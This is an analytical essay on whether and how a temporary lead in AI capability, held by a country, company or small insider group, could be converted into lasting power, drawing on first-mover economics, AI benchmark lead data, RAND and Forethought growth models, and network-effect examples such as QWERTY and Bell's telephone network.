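# How a temporary AI lead could be turned into lasting power

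## What it means for a position to outlast a lead

The company or government with the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) seldom keeps its lead for long, because rivals build something comparable within months. But while it is ahead, it can use its advantage to gain things it will keep after rivals catch up, such as money, land, patents, customers who would find it expensive to leave, and a say in making the rules. Researchers who study how AI might concentrate power want to know how much of this a temporary leader could gain, and in particular how much a handful of people inside one AI company could.

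Memory chips are an example from outside AI. DRAM, the working memory in computers, comes in generations, and Samsung was first to market in several of them in a row. *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, a 2012 handbook chapter by Lieberman and Montgomery, describes how Samsung earned high profits at the start of each generation, when it had a dominant market share and little price competition. Each head start ended once other firms were selling the same generation of chip, but Samsung still had the profits and spent them on being first again.

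A *lead* is the period in which one actor has AI clearly more capable than anything its rivals can use. It ends at *catch-up*, when rivals can use AI about as capable as the leader's. A *position* is a right, asset, office or dependence that gives its holder power and can exist without the lead. Samsung's position, for example, was cash. *Conversion* means using a lead to obtain a position. The *insider group* is the few people in or over an AI developer who can use or direct its unreleased systems. It might include some executives, researchers with access, or an official who can give the company orders. The group is much smaller than the company, and what the company gains does not automatically belong to the group.

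### Three things that people run together

One possibility is a lead that never ends. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief in such a lead the dominance doctrine. On this view, AI systems eventually do most of the work of AI research. Progress then depends on how good those systems are at research, so whoever has the best ones also improves fastest, and the gap widens by itself. Even a small lead at that point is enough. The leader then develops weapons that nobody can counter and, if it wants, stops everyone else's AI programs by threat or by force. Whether research would compound like this is disputed (RAND has a model of it), but if it did, the leader would not need to convert its lead into another form of power, because nobody would catch up.

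A leader can also prolong its lead by slowing its rivals, for example by restricting exports of advanced chips. This gives the leader more time, but it has to keep the restrictions in place. If a rival finds another way to get the chips, the leader is left with whatever else it gained in the meantime.

Another route is exchange, the main subject here. The leader uses its better AI to get something other than an AI advantage, then keeps it after losing the lead as expected. This requires less of the technology than permanent superiority does, because it works even if rivals catch up as fast as they always have.

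### Where the question comes from

Business scholars were asking a version of it long before anyone applied it to AI. Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-mover advantages*, surveyed the research on what a firm gains from having been first, as distinct from being better. They traced the gain to three sources:

- technological leadership, where the firm can make something that others cannot make yet;
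- preemption, where it acquires a scarce asset before rivals can, or before they see its value (a raw material, a location, a place in consumers' minds);
- switching costs, meaning what a buyer loses in money, time or data by changing supplier, such as retrained staff, replaced software or forfeited frequent-flyer miles.

Ten years later they added network effects, where a product is worth more to each user the more other people use it.

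Technological leadership is the lead itself, while the other sources on this list are things a firm can exchange its lead for. A patent can turn part of the lead into a legal right, but in the survey evidence that Lieberman and Montgomery cited, patents were important in relatively few industries, fewer than lead time and learning by doing were.

They are also far more sceptical of "first-mover advantage" than popular use of the term suggests. They think readers should be suspicious of any claim to such an advantage that doesn't name a plausible mechanism. Followers often do better, because they can free-ride on the pioneer's research and on customers the pioneer has already educated. In one data set that they cite, pioneers were more profitable for the first 12 to 14 years and followers after that. A strong position is also lost if its market disappears. Digital Equipment Corporation pioneered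 the minicomputer with great success, then failed when personal computers took over. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a firm's skill may explain both its success and its being first. This applies to Samsung, whose engineers might have made a lot of money from second place.

The version about AI that people now discuss comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AI that can do research to compress a century of technological progress into about a decade, and they list ways this could concentrate power. In one, countries or companies at the technological frontier convert "their temporary advantage into permanent dominance" by seizing sources of power that nobody has exploited yet. These leaders might use exclusive deals or land purchases to secure rare earths, semiconductor materials or sites for power stations before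 others recognise their value. They might build huge solar farms on the high seas or in space, where the law is unclear and a physical presence is hard to dislodge. They might also file patents in unprecedented numbers, or use their influence while they have it to shape national and international regulation.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give no case in which any of these barriers worked and no estimate of how long each would take. They conclude that such barriers could make catching up "practically impossible for later entrants", which shifts the argument from holding a position to keeping a lead. Owning the best sites for power stations is a position even if rivals catch up in AI. It prevents them from catching up only if they need those sites. The previous item in their list is about lasting leads. Suppose two countries follow the same growth curve, one of them a year ahead. If growth is exponential,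 the richer country stays richer by the same ratio. If the growth rate itself keeps rising, the ratio grows, although the lead is still one year.

Anthropic, an AI developer, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have also argued that a temporary lead could become durable. The three statements do not describe the same thing. The earliest, in Anthropic's pitch deck for investors, describes a lead that never ends. In the deck, which TechCrunch reported on in 2023 and Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic said that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

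In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". The coalition would prolong its lead by securing its own supply chain and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority. It would also offer to share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support, until the remaining adversaries were better off giving up the competition. This offer would convert the lead rather than just prolong it, because the coalition would trade access to a capability that others lack for their allegiance. Amodei thought the coalition might in this way turn superiority in AI into a durable advantage, but he called this very difficult to achieve.

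Three months later Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". His reason was that AI systems can help make even smarter AI systems, so he was again describing a lead that sustains itself, rather than one exchanged for something else, as "parlayed" might suggest. In his argument, export controls would keep China from getting the millions of chips it would need to compete. He hedged the claim about a durable advantage too, calling it "at least the possibility".

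Both essays are about countries. If the United States and its allies hold an advantage for decades, it doesn't follow that anyone at Anthropic will have one too.

### How long AI leads have lasted

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, was a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports figures from the Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee showing that the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the middle of 2026. The median stay was about seven weeks. So far the prediction in Anthropic's pitch deck looks doubtful, but it was about the cycles after 2026, which have hardly begun.

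Seven weeks is a poor measure of a company's lead because it tracks individual models, and a company often replaces its own. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, each scoring higher than the one before. The company was at or near the top for much longer than any of its models.

On the other hand, many of these record-holders were barely ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026 with scores of 155.55 and 155.85, and the confidence interval around each score is more than ten points wide. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above both in the table Epoch published in May, but below both in a later edition. If a lead requires *clearly* more capable AI, there was probably no lead in those weeks.

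A better measure is how long it takes before others can use something as good as what the leader had. Open-weight models are useful for this, since anyone can download and run them. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been on average four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found in October 2025. The average gap was 8 index points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Particular skills can take longer to spread. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026.

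These could all be underestimates. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting services for the open models, and a bad host makes a model look worse than it is. Even if doubled, a four-month gap would be short by the standards of other industries. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a 1981 study which found that imitators had duplicated 60 percent of patented innovations within four years, and they treat that as fast.

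Followers who are four months behind will match the leader's current capability in four months, but the leader will have advanced by then, so a gap will remain. For some purposes, what matters is having reached a certain level of capability. If finding undervalued land takes a certain level of skill, followers will have that skill four months after the leader, but the land will already be taken. For other purposes, such as winning a contest against an opponent who also uses AI, the current difference in capability matters.

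### What insiders can use before a release

All of these figures count from when a model becomes public or when its developer announces it, but the insider group can use it earlier. The table behind Epoch AI's index gives OpenAI's o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, nearly four months later, and people at OpenAI must have been using it before the announcement. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that selected partners were already using it to find and fix bugs ahead of the public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record from before Mythos. The timing does not prove that Mythos found them, but it suggests that a model can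 have large effects while most people cannot use it.

How much insiders' early access adds to a lead depends on who they are ahead of. Suppose the leader releases a system *g* before a rival releases an equally good one. The leader's insiders use their system for *d* before its release, and the rival's insiders use theirs for *r* before its release. The public gets the leader's system *d* after the leader's insiders did. The rival releases its equivalent *g + d* after the leader's insiders began, but its own insiders start *r* before that release, so they are *g + d − r* behind the leader's insiders.

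Suppose that the two releases are four months apart and that both companies hold their systems back for four months. The leader's insiders are then four months ahead of the public, but would have no lead over it without the delay. They are also four months ahead of the other company's insiders, as they would be without the delay. When every developer delays release in this way, none extends its lead over the others, but each extends its insiders' lead over everyone else, including regulators, legislators, landowners and most of the people from whom an insider group might want to obtain something. Outsiders can rarely observe the delay, *d*, so the length of an insider lead is less certain than the gap between public releases.

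### Three questions to ask of any position

The build time of a position runs from the first step to the point at which the position would survive others catching up, which can be long after a contract is signed. Better AI does not shorten all of it, because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, faster technology does not speed up people or institutions with fixed schedules. An insider group with a very capable system could draft ten thousand patent applications in a week, but it would still have to wait for the patent office like any other applicant.

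*Does keeping the position require the lead?* If the leader's AI became no better than anyone else's, the leader would still have the land it owns outright. It might well lose a customer who renews every year because the product is the best available, in which case that customer's business depended on the lead. Most positions fall between these two, and Lieberman and Montgomery think that all advantages eventually erode unless the holder keeps working to maintain them.

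*Who can undo a position?* A court can void a patent, a legislature can tax or expropriate land, and a regulator can order a company to let customers take their data elsewhere. An insider group has a further problem because the company usually owns whatever the group obtains. A board can dismiss executives, shareholders can replace a board, and a government has considerable power over all of them. A position that makes the company powerful for thirty years may leave the people who built it with nothing, unless they also control the company in a way that is hard to reverse. After others catch up, the people who want to undo the position will have AI as good as the AI used to build it.

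## When a lead sustains itself and when it fades

An AI lead may grow over time, since better AI can speed up the leader's research or earn the money for more chips. But competitors can also copy the leader's work, which helps them catch up. Much of the disagreement about whether a lead could last indefinitely is about which effect is stronger.

### Three gaps and three equations

Sytsma (2026) modelled this contest in *Decisive Economic Advantage* for RAND, an American policy research organisation. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and both use artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can do any work a human can. The leader has better AI (the technology gap), uses AI more widely across its economy (the deployment gap), and has more chips, data centres and electricity for running AI (the hardware gap). Sytsma measures these gaps in logarithms, so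 0 means the two economies are equal and 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much as the follower.

The head start comes from outside the model. For a set number of months something pushes all three gaps wider, and then the push dies away. After that the gaps follow these equations:

- yearly change in the technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap
- yearly change in the deployment gap = λz × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap − τ × hardware shortfall
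- yearly change in the hardware gap = λh × hardware gap + μ × income gap

Each λ is the rate at which a gap would grow or shrink on its own. When λ is negative, the gap closes because the follower imitates and invests. If λx is −0.14, for example, the technology gap halves in about five years. The technology gap widens by itself if λx is positive, because the leader's better AI is also better at improving AI.

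The other terms link the gaps. An economy that uses more AI learns more about how to improve it (β). Better AI is worth using in more places (ρ). A richer economy can buy more hardware (μ), and the leader is richer because its AI is better and does more of the work. The hardware shortfall is zero while the leader has enough chips for all the AI it wants to run. When its deployment gap outgrows its hardware gap, τ pulls deployment back. The hardware gap then replaces the deployment gap in the first equation, because the leader learns only from AI that is running.

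Now suppose that λx, λz and λh are all negative, so that each gap would close on its own. The leader can still pull away. If hardware is plentiful, better technology leads to more deployment, which leads to better technology. This loop overcomes imitation when

β × ρ > λx × λz.

Sytsma calls it the development flywheel. If hardware is scarce, the loop has to go through money. Better technology raises income, income buys hardware, and running more AI on that hardware improves the technology. The leader pulls away when

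β × μ > λx × (λh + μ).

The μ on the right is there because extra hardware also raises income, which pays for more hardware and so slows the closing of the hardware gap. (This version assumes that investment responds quickly when an economy becomes more productive. With slower investment the algebra gets longer, and income gaps take longer to open.)

In this model, a lead of any size grows if the relevant condition holds and shrinks if it doesn't, regardless of how many months the lead has lasted.

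Sytsma gives sample values for several scenarios. In the three below, λx, λz and λh are equal to each other.

| Scenario | Each λ | β | ρ | μ | Plentiful hardware: β × ρ against λx × λz | Scarce hardware: β × μ against λx × (λh + μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 < 0.0625, closes | 0.0005 < 0.06, closes |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.08 > 0.0225, widens | 0.01 < 0.015, closes |
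| Development flywheel | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 > 0.04, widens | 0.09 > 0.02, widens |

In the scaling wall scenario, imitation is fast and the feedback loops are weak, so the gaps close whether hardware is plentiful or scarce. In the development flywheel scenario, the gaps widen in both cases, even though imitation alone would halve each gap in three and a half years. They would double about once a year if hardware stayed plentiful, but with the values assumed here the leader soon runs short of it, and the gaps then double about every four and a half years.

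In the stable gap case, the leader would pull away for good if chips were unlimited. The gap closes only because deployment outgrows the hardware, which leaves the leader with the weaker loop through income. Raising μ from just 0.05 to 0.065 would reverse this result. With the original values, the gaps halve about every 32 years in the long run, which is mathematically convergence but slow enough that most leaders would still value the lead.

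### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges in 4,000 runs in total, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. The gaps closed in 20 to 24 percent of the runs. The length of the head start made almost no difference to this share, because neither condition includes it.

A longer lead made the outcome more extreme. Sytsma counted the runs in which the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. This happened in 39 percent of runs with a three-month lead and slow investment, and in 62 percent of runs with a two-year lead and fast investment. In the remaining runs the gap was widening, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer.

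Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had a positive λx, which means the technology was self-reinforcing. Another 80 runs reached that gap by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two did so through the development flywheel with plentiful hardware.

Sytsma then let the follower fight back once the leader was five times richer. In one package, which Sytsma calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains and slows its research. Where technology was self-reinforcing, even the strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in only 11.5 percent of cases and delayed it by 1.3 years on average in the others. Where technology was not self-reinforcing, a medium version prevented the gap in 67.5 percent of cases and a strong one in 92.8 percent. A milder package, which limits the leader's sales in other countries, prevented the gap in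 under 1 percent of the self-reinforcing cases and at most 19 percent of the rest. If the follower began early enough, strong denial prevented the gap in about a quarter of the self-reinforcing cases.

### How much of this Sytsma put in

These percentages are shares of draws from ranges that Sytsma chose, not probabilities, and the range for λx strongly affects them. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of draws assume self-reinforcement from the start. Any positive λx satisfies both conditions because it makes the right-hand side zero or negative.

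About half of Sytsma's 4,000 runs reached a hundredfold gap, but that share depends on the range from which λx was drawn. By a rough calculation, if 62.5 percent of the runs had a positive λx, which makes a lead self-reinforcing, then about 78 percent of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 to 6 percent of the others. Had Sytsma drawn λx from −0.30 to 0.10 instead, only a quarter of the draws would have been positive, and the overall share of hundredfold gaps would probably have been under a quarter.

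The upper limit of 0.50 also looks doubtful. Sytsma starts from an estimate that progress in AI software has been worth a doubling of computing power every six months. Sytsma then assumes that automated research would make this progress four times as fast, that half of it matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays out of the follower's reach. On these assumptions the technology gap widens by about 0.5 a year. But λx is the rate at which the gap widens *per unit of gap*. The two rates agree only when the gap is 1, which means the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. In the model, the gap widens more slowly than the estimate implies when it is below 1, and increasingly faster than the estimate implies as it grows past 1.

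At the other end of the range, a λx of −0.30 halves the technology gap in a little over two years. Sytsma based this figure on studies of how quickly research results in general lose their value. Open AI models have recently matched particular closed ones within a few months. That isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that the range should allow for faster imitation.

Late intervention also performs poorly partly because of the effect sizes the model assumes. Medium-strength denial lowers λx by 0.04, and strong denial lowers it by 0.06. If λx starts at 0.3, neither is enough to make it negative. A government that could completely stop the leader from automating its research would do much better, but Sytsma did not simulate that.

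Sytsma writes that the results show the direction and strength of competitive pressures and are not forecasts. The model assumes that AGI reliably does what its operators want. It also doesn't let followers advance faster when they are far behind, even though they then have more to copy. Sytsma notes that where the gap would otherwise grow forever, adding this effect would typically keep it finite, though very large.

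The model treats the leader as an entire economy, which is its main limitation for judging what an insider group could gain. No handful of people at an AI company decides how much of a country's income goes into data centres. A company has a similar loop, in which revenue buys chips that make better models possible, but the company, rather than the insiders, owns what the loop builds.

### Outgrowing everyone else

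Tom Davidson gets a similar result from economic size alone in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. He describes the piece as speculative.

Economies have recently doubled about every 30 years. Davidson thinks that growth could instead keep speeding up after AGI, if AGI also controls machines that do physical work. Spending on machines would then amount to buying workers, and their output would pay for more machines. He uses the formula

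Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Under this formula the growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy of twice the size grows twice as fast.

If two economies have outputs of 60 and 40 and k is 0.001, they start out growing at 6 and 4 percent a year. The larger one's share of total output rises from 60 percent to 69 percent after ten years, 86 percent after fifteen and 93 percent after sixteen. The formula gives it infinite output before the end of the seventeenth year, which is impossible, so at best the formula describes growth until the economy hits some physical limit. Davidson also points out that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth by much.

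A lead is harder to sustain when countries trade freely, because growth then depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if it acted alone, the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. Together with its allies, it already has more than half.

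A bloc that left world trade would lose things it can't make, such as parts of the supply chain for chips. Davidson supposes that the break might cut everyone's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of the remaining output, and if its economy was doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. It might not have to leave, because threatening to do so could get it good trade terms.

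He takes copying much more seriously. A follower can skip the research and imitate the result, which is how Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. He writes that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, along with one graph, made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Physical products are even harder to keep secret, since a rival can buy one and take it apart.

The leading country's own companies would also spread the technology. AI that can do mental work but has few robots for physical work is most valuable when combined with factories and workers, and most of those are abroad. American AI companies would compete to direct German workers in German factories, and many of the first advanced robots would end up in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid sales that make the United States richer.

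Partners may also refuse to join a bloc that plans to outgrow the rest, because a smaller group within it could later do the same to them. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and within a single country the government could stop anyone from splitting off.

He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. (He has a separate argument about unclaimed resources, mainly in space.) He suggests two actors who might make that effort. One is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. The other is a small group that has staged a coup and uses obedient AI to run the government and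 much of the economy. This group would control the state before the country outgrew any others, so growth would add to power it had already gained in some other way.

### Could one company do it?

Davidson also considers a single company, which is closer to an insider group. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its research and then buying most of the world's AI chips, by lobbying for favourable rules, or by sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour for some months or years.

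The company would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as machines and factories. Forethought estimates that the world's total is worth around $400 trillion, so no company could buy that share. It would instead have to build machines that build more machines. Davidson supposes that the company starts with $1 trillion worth of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. If its stock doubles every month, the company ends with $512 trillion worth.

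When he wrote this, he expected physical capital to double about once a year after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion grows to $1.7 trillion in nine months and takes more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion. He called the outcome plausible but unlikely. In a later note he raised his estimate, because he now thinks the company would have AI well beyond the first AGI by the time it started building. The outcome would still require the government not to intervene while the company acquired an industrial base it could use for weapons.

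The company could fail at this and still own 1.7 trillion dollars' worth of factories after its monopoly ended.

### Why capability gaps tend to close

Davidson is unsure how fast technology would spread after AGI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Abiri (2025) argues that AI already spreads too fast for anyone to stay ahead. He criticizes governments that drop safety rules to win a race, and says they rely on a "durable lead assumption", the belief that a burst of speed can produce a technological gap that rivals cannot quickly close.

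His evidence comes from the contest between the United States and China. On a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent in January 2024 and by 1.7 percent in February 2025. During 2024 the gap on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. Yet the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and nearly twelve times as much private investment.

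These numbers are old, and exam scores exaggerate convergence because two models near full marks look alike even when their abilities differ. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, which suggests that the gap remained after those scores had converged. Abiri's explanation of why leads fade is more useful than his figures. The cost of running AI fell 280-fold in about two years, companies published or leaked their models, and researchers took what they knew to new employers. Export controls on chips slowed Chinese companies but also pushed them to develop more efficient methods.

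Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority let a country establish dominant standards or secure critical infrastructure. Either would convert a temporary lead into lasting power. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the winner of such a race could completely dominate the losers, but a winner could fall far short of that and still gain a lasting advantage.

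*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect gaps to close. Developers train a language model to predict text, and the model's *loss* measures how badly it does this. More computing power reduces the loss, with diminishing returns. The paper models a "meek" developer whose training budget stays at $1,000 and a rival that starts with the same budget but multiplies it by about 3.6 every year. Better chips and algorithms multiply what a dollar buys by about 3.9 a year for both.

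The rival's effective computing power therefore grows 14-fold a year, while the meek developer's grows 3.9-fold. The difference in loss grows at first, peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, because the rival has less and less left to gain. It shrinks slowly, and with the paper's values about 44 percent of the peak difference remains ten years after the start. Gundlach and his co-authors see this period as an opportunity for regulators, but warn that small groups could use it to accumulate power and influence.

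Their result applies to AI that imitates human text, and they are unsure whether it also holds for systems that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves. They also assume that better algorithms reach everyone at the same rate. This excludes the case that produced nearly all of Sytsma's hundredfold gaps, in which the leader's AI improves itself and the follower doesn't get the benefit. So we can't use their model to tell whether λx is positive, because they have in effect assumed that it isn't.

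Members of the same MIT research group have since narrowed the claim. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that whether a gap closes depends on what one measures. If the measure has a maximum, as an exam score does, the gap eventually closes even when one developer's computing power grows exponentially faster. If it has no maximum, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is computing power. Log log C itself grows very slowly, rising by the same amount each time C is squared.

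Whether a lead appears to grow or shrink can therefore depend on how it is measured. Suppose the leader's AI makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps and the follower's once in 500. On a ten-step task they succeed 99 and 98 percent of the time, a difference few customers would notice. But the longest task each can finish half the time is about 690 steps for the leader and 350 for the follower. If both become ten times as reliable, they succeed on the short task 99.9 and 99.8 percent of the time, and the longest tasks grow to about 6,900 and 3,500 steps. The gap in success rates shrinks to a tenth of its former size, while the gap in task length grows tenfold.

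In chess, for example, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so anyone who only wants to beat humans has no use for a stronger program, though more computing power can still help against another program. Fogelson and colleagues add that in a winner-takes-all contest, the reward may go to the best system even if it is only slightly better. A leader using AI to outbid a rival that also has AI may be in that situation.

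They also acknowledge that a company could keep its best algorithms secret, which would slow everyone else down. As long as some improvements still spread, gaps between companies on measures with a maximum eventually close, but they typically grow first. Closing them could take a long time, which matters to anyone trying to limit what the leader does in the meantime.

### How fast the position itself decays

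Sytsma's model includes one position, the leader's extra hardware, which decays at its own rate, λh. Sytsma drew this rate from a range of roughly 10 to 37 percent a year. Other positions also decay at their own rates, which may be unrelated to how fast rivals catch up in AI.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the rate of erosion matters. Suppose a leader uses a six-month lead to build two positions of equal value. After rivals catch up, one position erodes at a continuous rate of 5 percent a year and the other at 100 percent a year. The share left after *t* years is e^(−rate × *t*), so the second position still has 37 percent of its value after one year. After five years, the first has kept about 78 percent and the second under 1 percent.

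The lead was the same for both positions, so how long each one lasts depends on its rate of decay. A longer lead would do little to preserve the second. If the leader had a full year and built twice as much, the second position would still be worth under 2 percent of what six months had originally produced. To match what is left of the first, it would have to start out about 116 times as large.

Real positions rarely decay this smoothly. A company can lose customers a few at a time, but a ten-year licence may keep most of its value until shortly before it expires. A hostile legislature can also cancel the licence in its second year.

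## Users, data and the cost of switching

When rivals catch up, how fast a company loses customers depends on what keeps them besides the quality of its product. Switching costs, network effects and learning from user data can all keep customers. They do so in different ways, though people often treat them as the same thing.

Each user bears its own switching cost. A law firm that has built its document system around one AI supplier must pay to rebuild the system before leaving, even if no other firm uses that supplier. Sellers may also deliberately write such costs into their contracts, as Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* points out.

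A product has a network effect when its value to each user depends on who else uses it. Someone who leaves a telephone network loses touch with the people on it, even if the new telephone is free.

Farrell and Klemperer write in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that switching costs give a seller power over its existing buyers, while network effects give it power over other buyers too. Sellers anticipate this, so they compete for customers with introductory offers and price wars, which can use up much of the later profit. A company with a clear lead may win customers more cheaply, because for a few months no competitor can match its product.

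*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models firms whose products improve with data from customers' use. In across-user learning, the firm pools data from all its customers, as when a search engine learns from millions of searches which results people click. In within-user learning, it learns from one customer's repeated use, as when an AI assistant remembers how somebody likes their reports written.

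Across-user learning resembles a network effect, because more users make the product better for everyone. But Hagiu and Wright argue in *Data-enabled learning* that it doesn't always create one, and that data network effects usually lock users in less than ordinary ones do. A telephone is useless if everyone else leaves the network, but an AI model stays as good as it was after the users who helped improve it leave. A user who wants to try a rival AI product therefore has less reason to wait for others to switch. Within-user learning is closer to a switching cost, since a customer who leaves has to start again with an assistant that knows nothing about them.

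How long a data advantage lasts depends on how much the product keeps improving as it learns from more data. If it stops improving noticeably after a million conversations, a leader with a hundred million has no advantage over a rival with one million. Hagiu and Wright warn in *Is knowledge power?* that learning from data does not guarantee a lasting barrier to rivals.

### A better product that nobody moves to

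Suppose 1,000 people use a free messaging service. Each gets $10 of value a month from its features, plus up to $10 from reaching the others, in proportion to how many use it. A rival then launches a free service with better features, worth $14 a month. The table shows what one person gets if nobody moves, if that person moves alone, and if everyone moves. Two of the rows also include a deduction for the time spent and data lost in moving, spread over the months of use.

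| Cost of switching, per month | Nobody moves | One person moves alone | Everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 | $14 | $24 |
| $3 | $20 | $11 | $21 |
| $5 | $20 | $9 | $19 |

When switching is free, everyone would be $4 better off if they all moved, but the first person to move loses $6. If a share *x* of the users has already moved, the rival's service is worth 14 + 10*x* dollars to each user and the old one 10 + 10(1 − *x*). The rival's service is the better choice once *x* passes 30 percent, so about 300 of the 1,000 users have to move at a loss before anyone gains by moving. A switching cost of $3 raises that share to 45 percent. If switching costs $5, users are better off staying even if they could all agree to leave together, because the cost exceeds the $4 gain.

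The old service loses its hold most easily if people can use both services. Someone who keeps the old one for reaching friends and adds the new one for its features gets $24 a month, minus the inconvenience of using two. If that inconvenience costs less than $4 a month, the person is better off even if nobody else switches. A converter that passes messages between the two services can also break the hold. Someone who switches alone then gets 14 + 10*q dollars a month, where *q* is the share of the network's value that survives the conversion, and is better off if *q* is above 0.6.

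Portable data helps less here because it lowers switching costs without changing the network effect. If users can take their message history with them and this removes the $3 switching cost, the share of users that has to move first falls from 45 to 30 percent, but the first person still loses by moving.

The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled how a market gets locked in to one technology in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Some prefer technology A and others B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose the people who prefer B value it *p* more than A when nobody has adopted either, and each earlier adopter adds *s* to a technology's value. They will choose A once it is ahead by more than *p*/*s* adopters. With *p* = 4 and *s* = 0.01, that is 400 adopters. After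 that everyone chooses A, and its lead can only grow. Luck in the order of early arrivals can give either technology such a lead, even the one that would have been worse in the long run.

In Arthur's model, an AI developer that is four months ahead gains a lasting hold only if it attracts enough adopters in those months. The model assumes that each adopter chooses once and picks only one technology, so it leaves out switching and the use of several technologies at once, both of which can break that hold.

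The best-known example of such lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew how to use them. This kept out the layout August Dvorak patented in 1936, although US Navy experiments suggested that its extra speed would repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

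Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that Dvorak's layout may never have been much better. They suspected that Dvorak, then a naval officer, was involved in the Navy's tests. They also cited a 1956 government study by Earle Strong, who retrained typists on Dvorak's layout until they regained their old speed, then gave them and a group of QWERTY typists further practice. The QWERTY typists improved more. If Dvorak's layout was no better, QWERTY's survival isn't evidence that a market can get stuck with a worse product.

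Liebowitz and Margolis seem to be right, but the dispute matters less here because a company that has lost its lead only needs customers to stay with a product about as good as the alternatives. That takes much less lock-in than keeping them on an inferior one. In the messaging example, if a rival had equal features, half of the users would need to move before anyone else gained by joining them.

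### Bell's telephone network

The early American telephone industry is a good test of how much advantage a network gives its owner without legal protection. Alexander Graham Bell's company had a monopoly because it held his two fundamental patents. The first expired in 1893 and the second, as *Telephomania* (2014) recounts, in 1894.

Theodore Vail, who became the company's general manager in 1878, prepared for the patents to expire. According to the website History of Computer Communications, the plan was to have working exchanges in all the major markets, connected to one another, before that happened. The company therefore had about fifteen years to turn a temporary legal monopoly into a network that could survive without patent protection.

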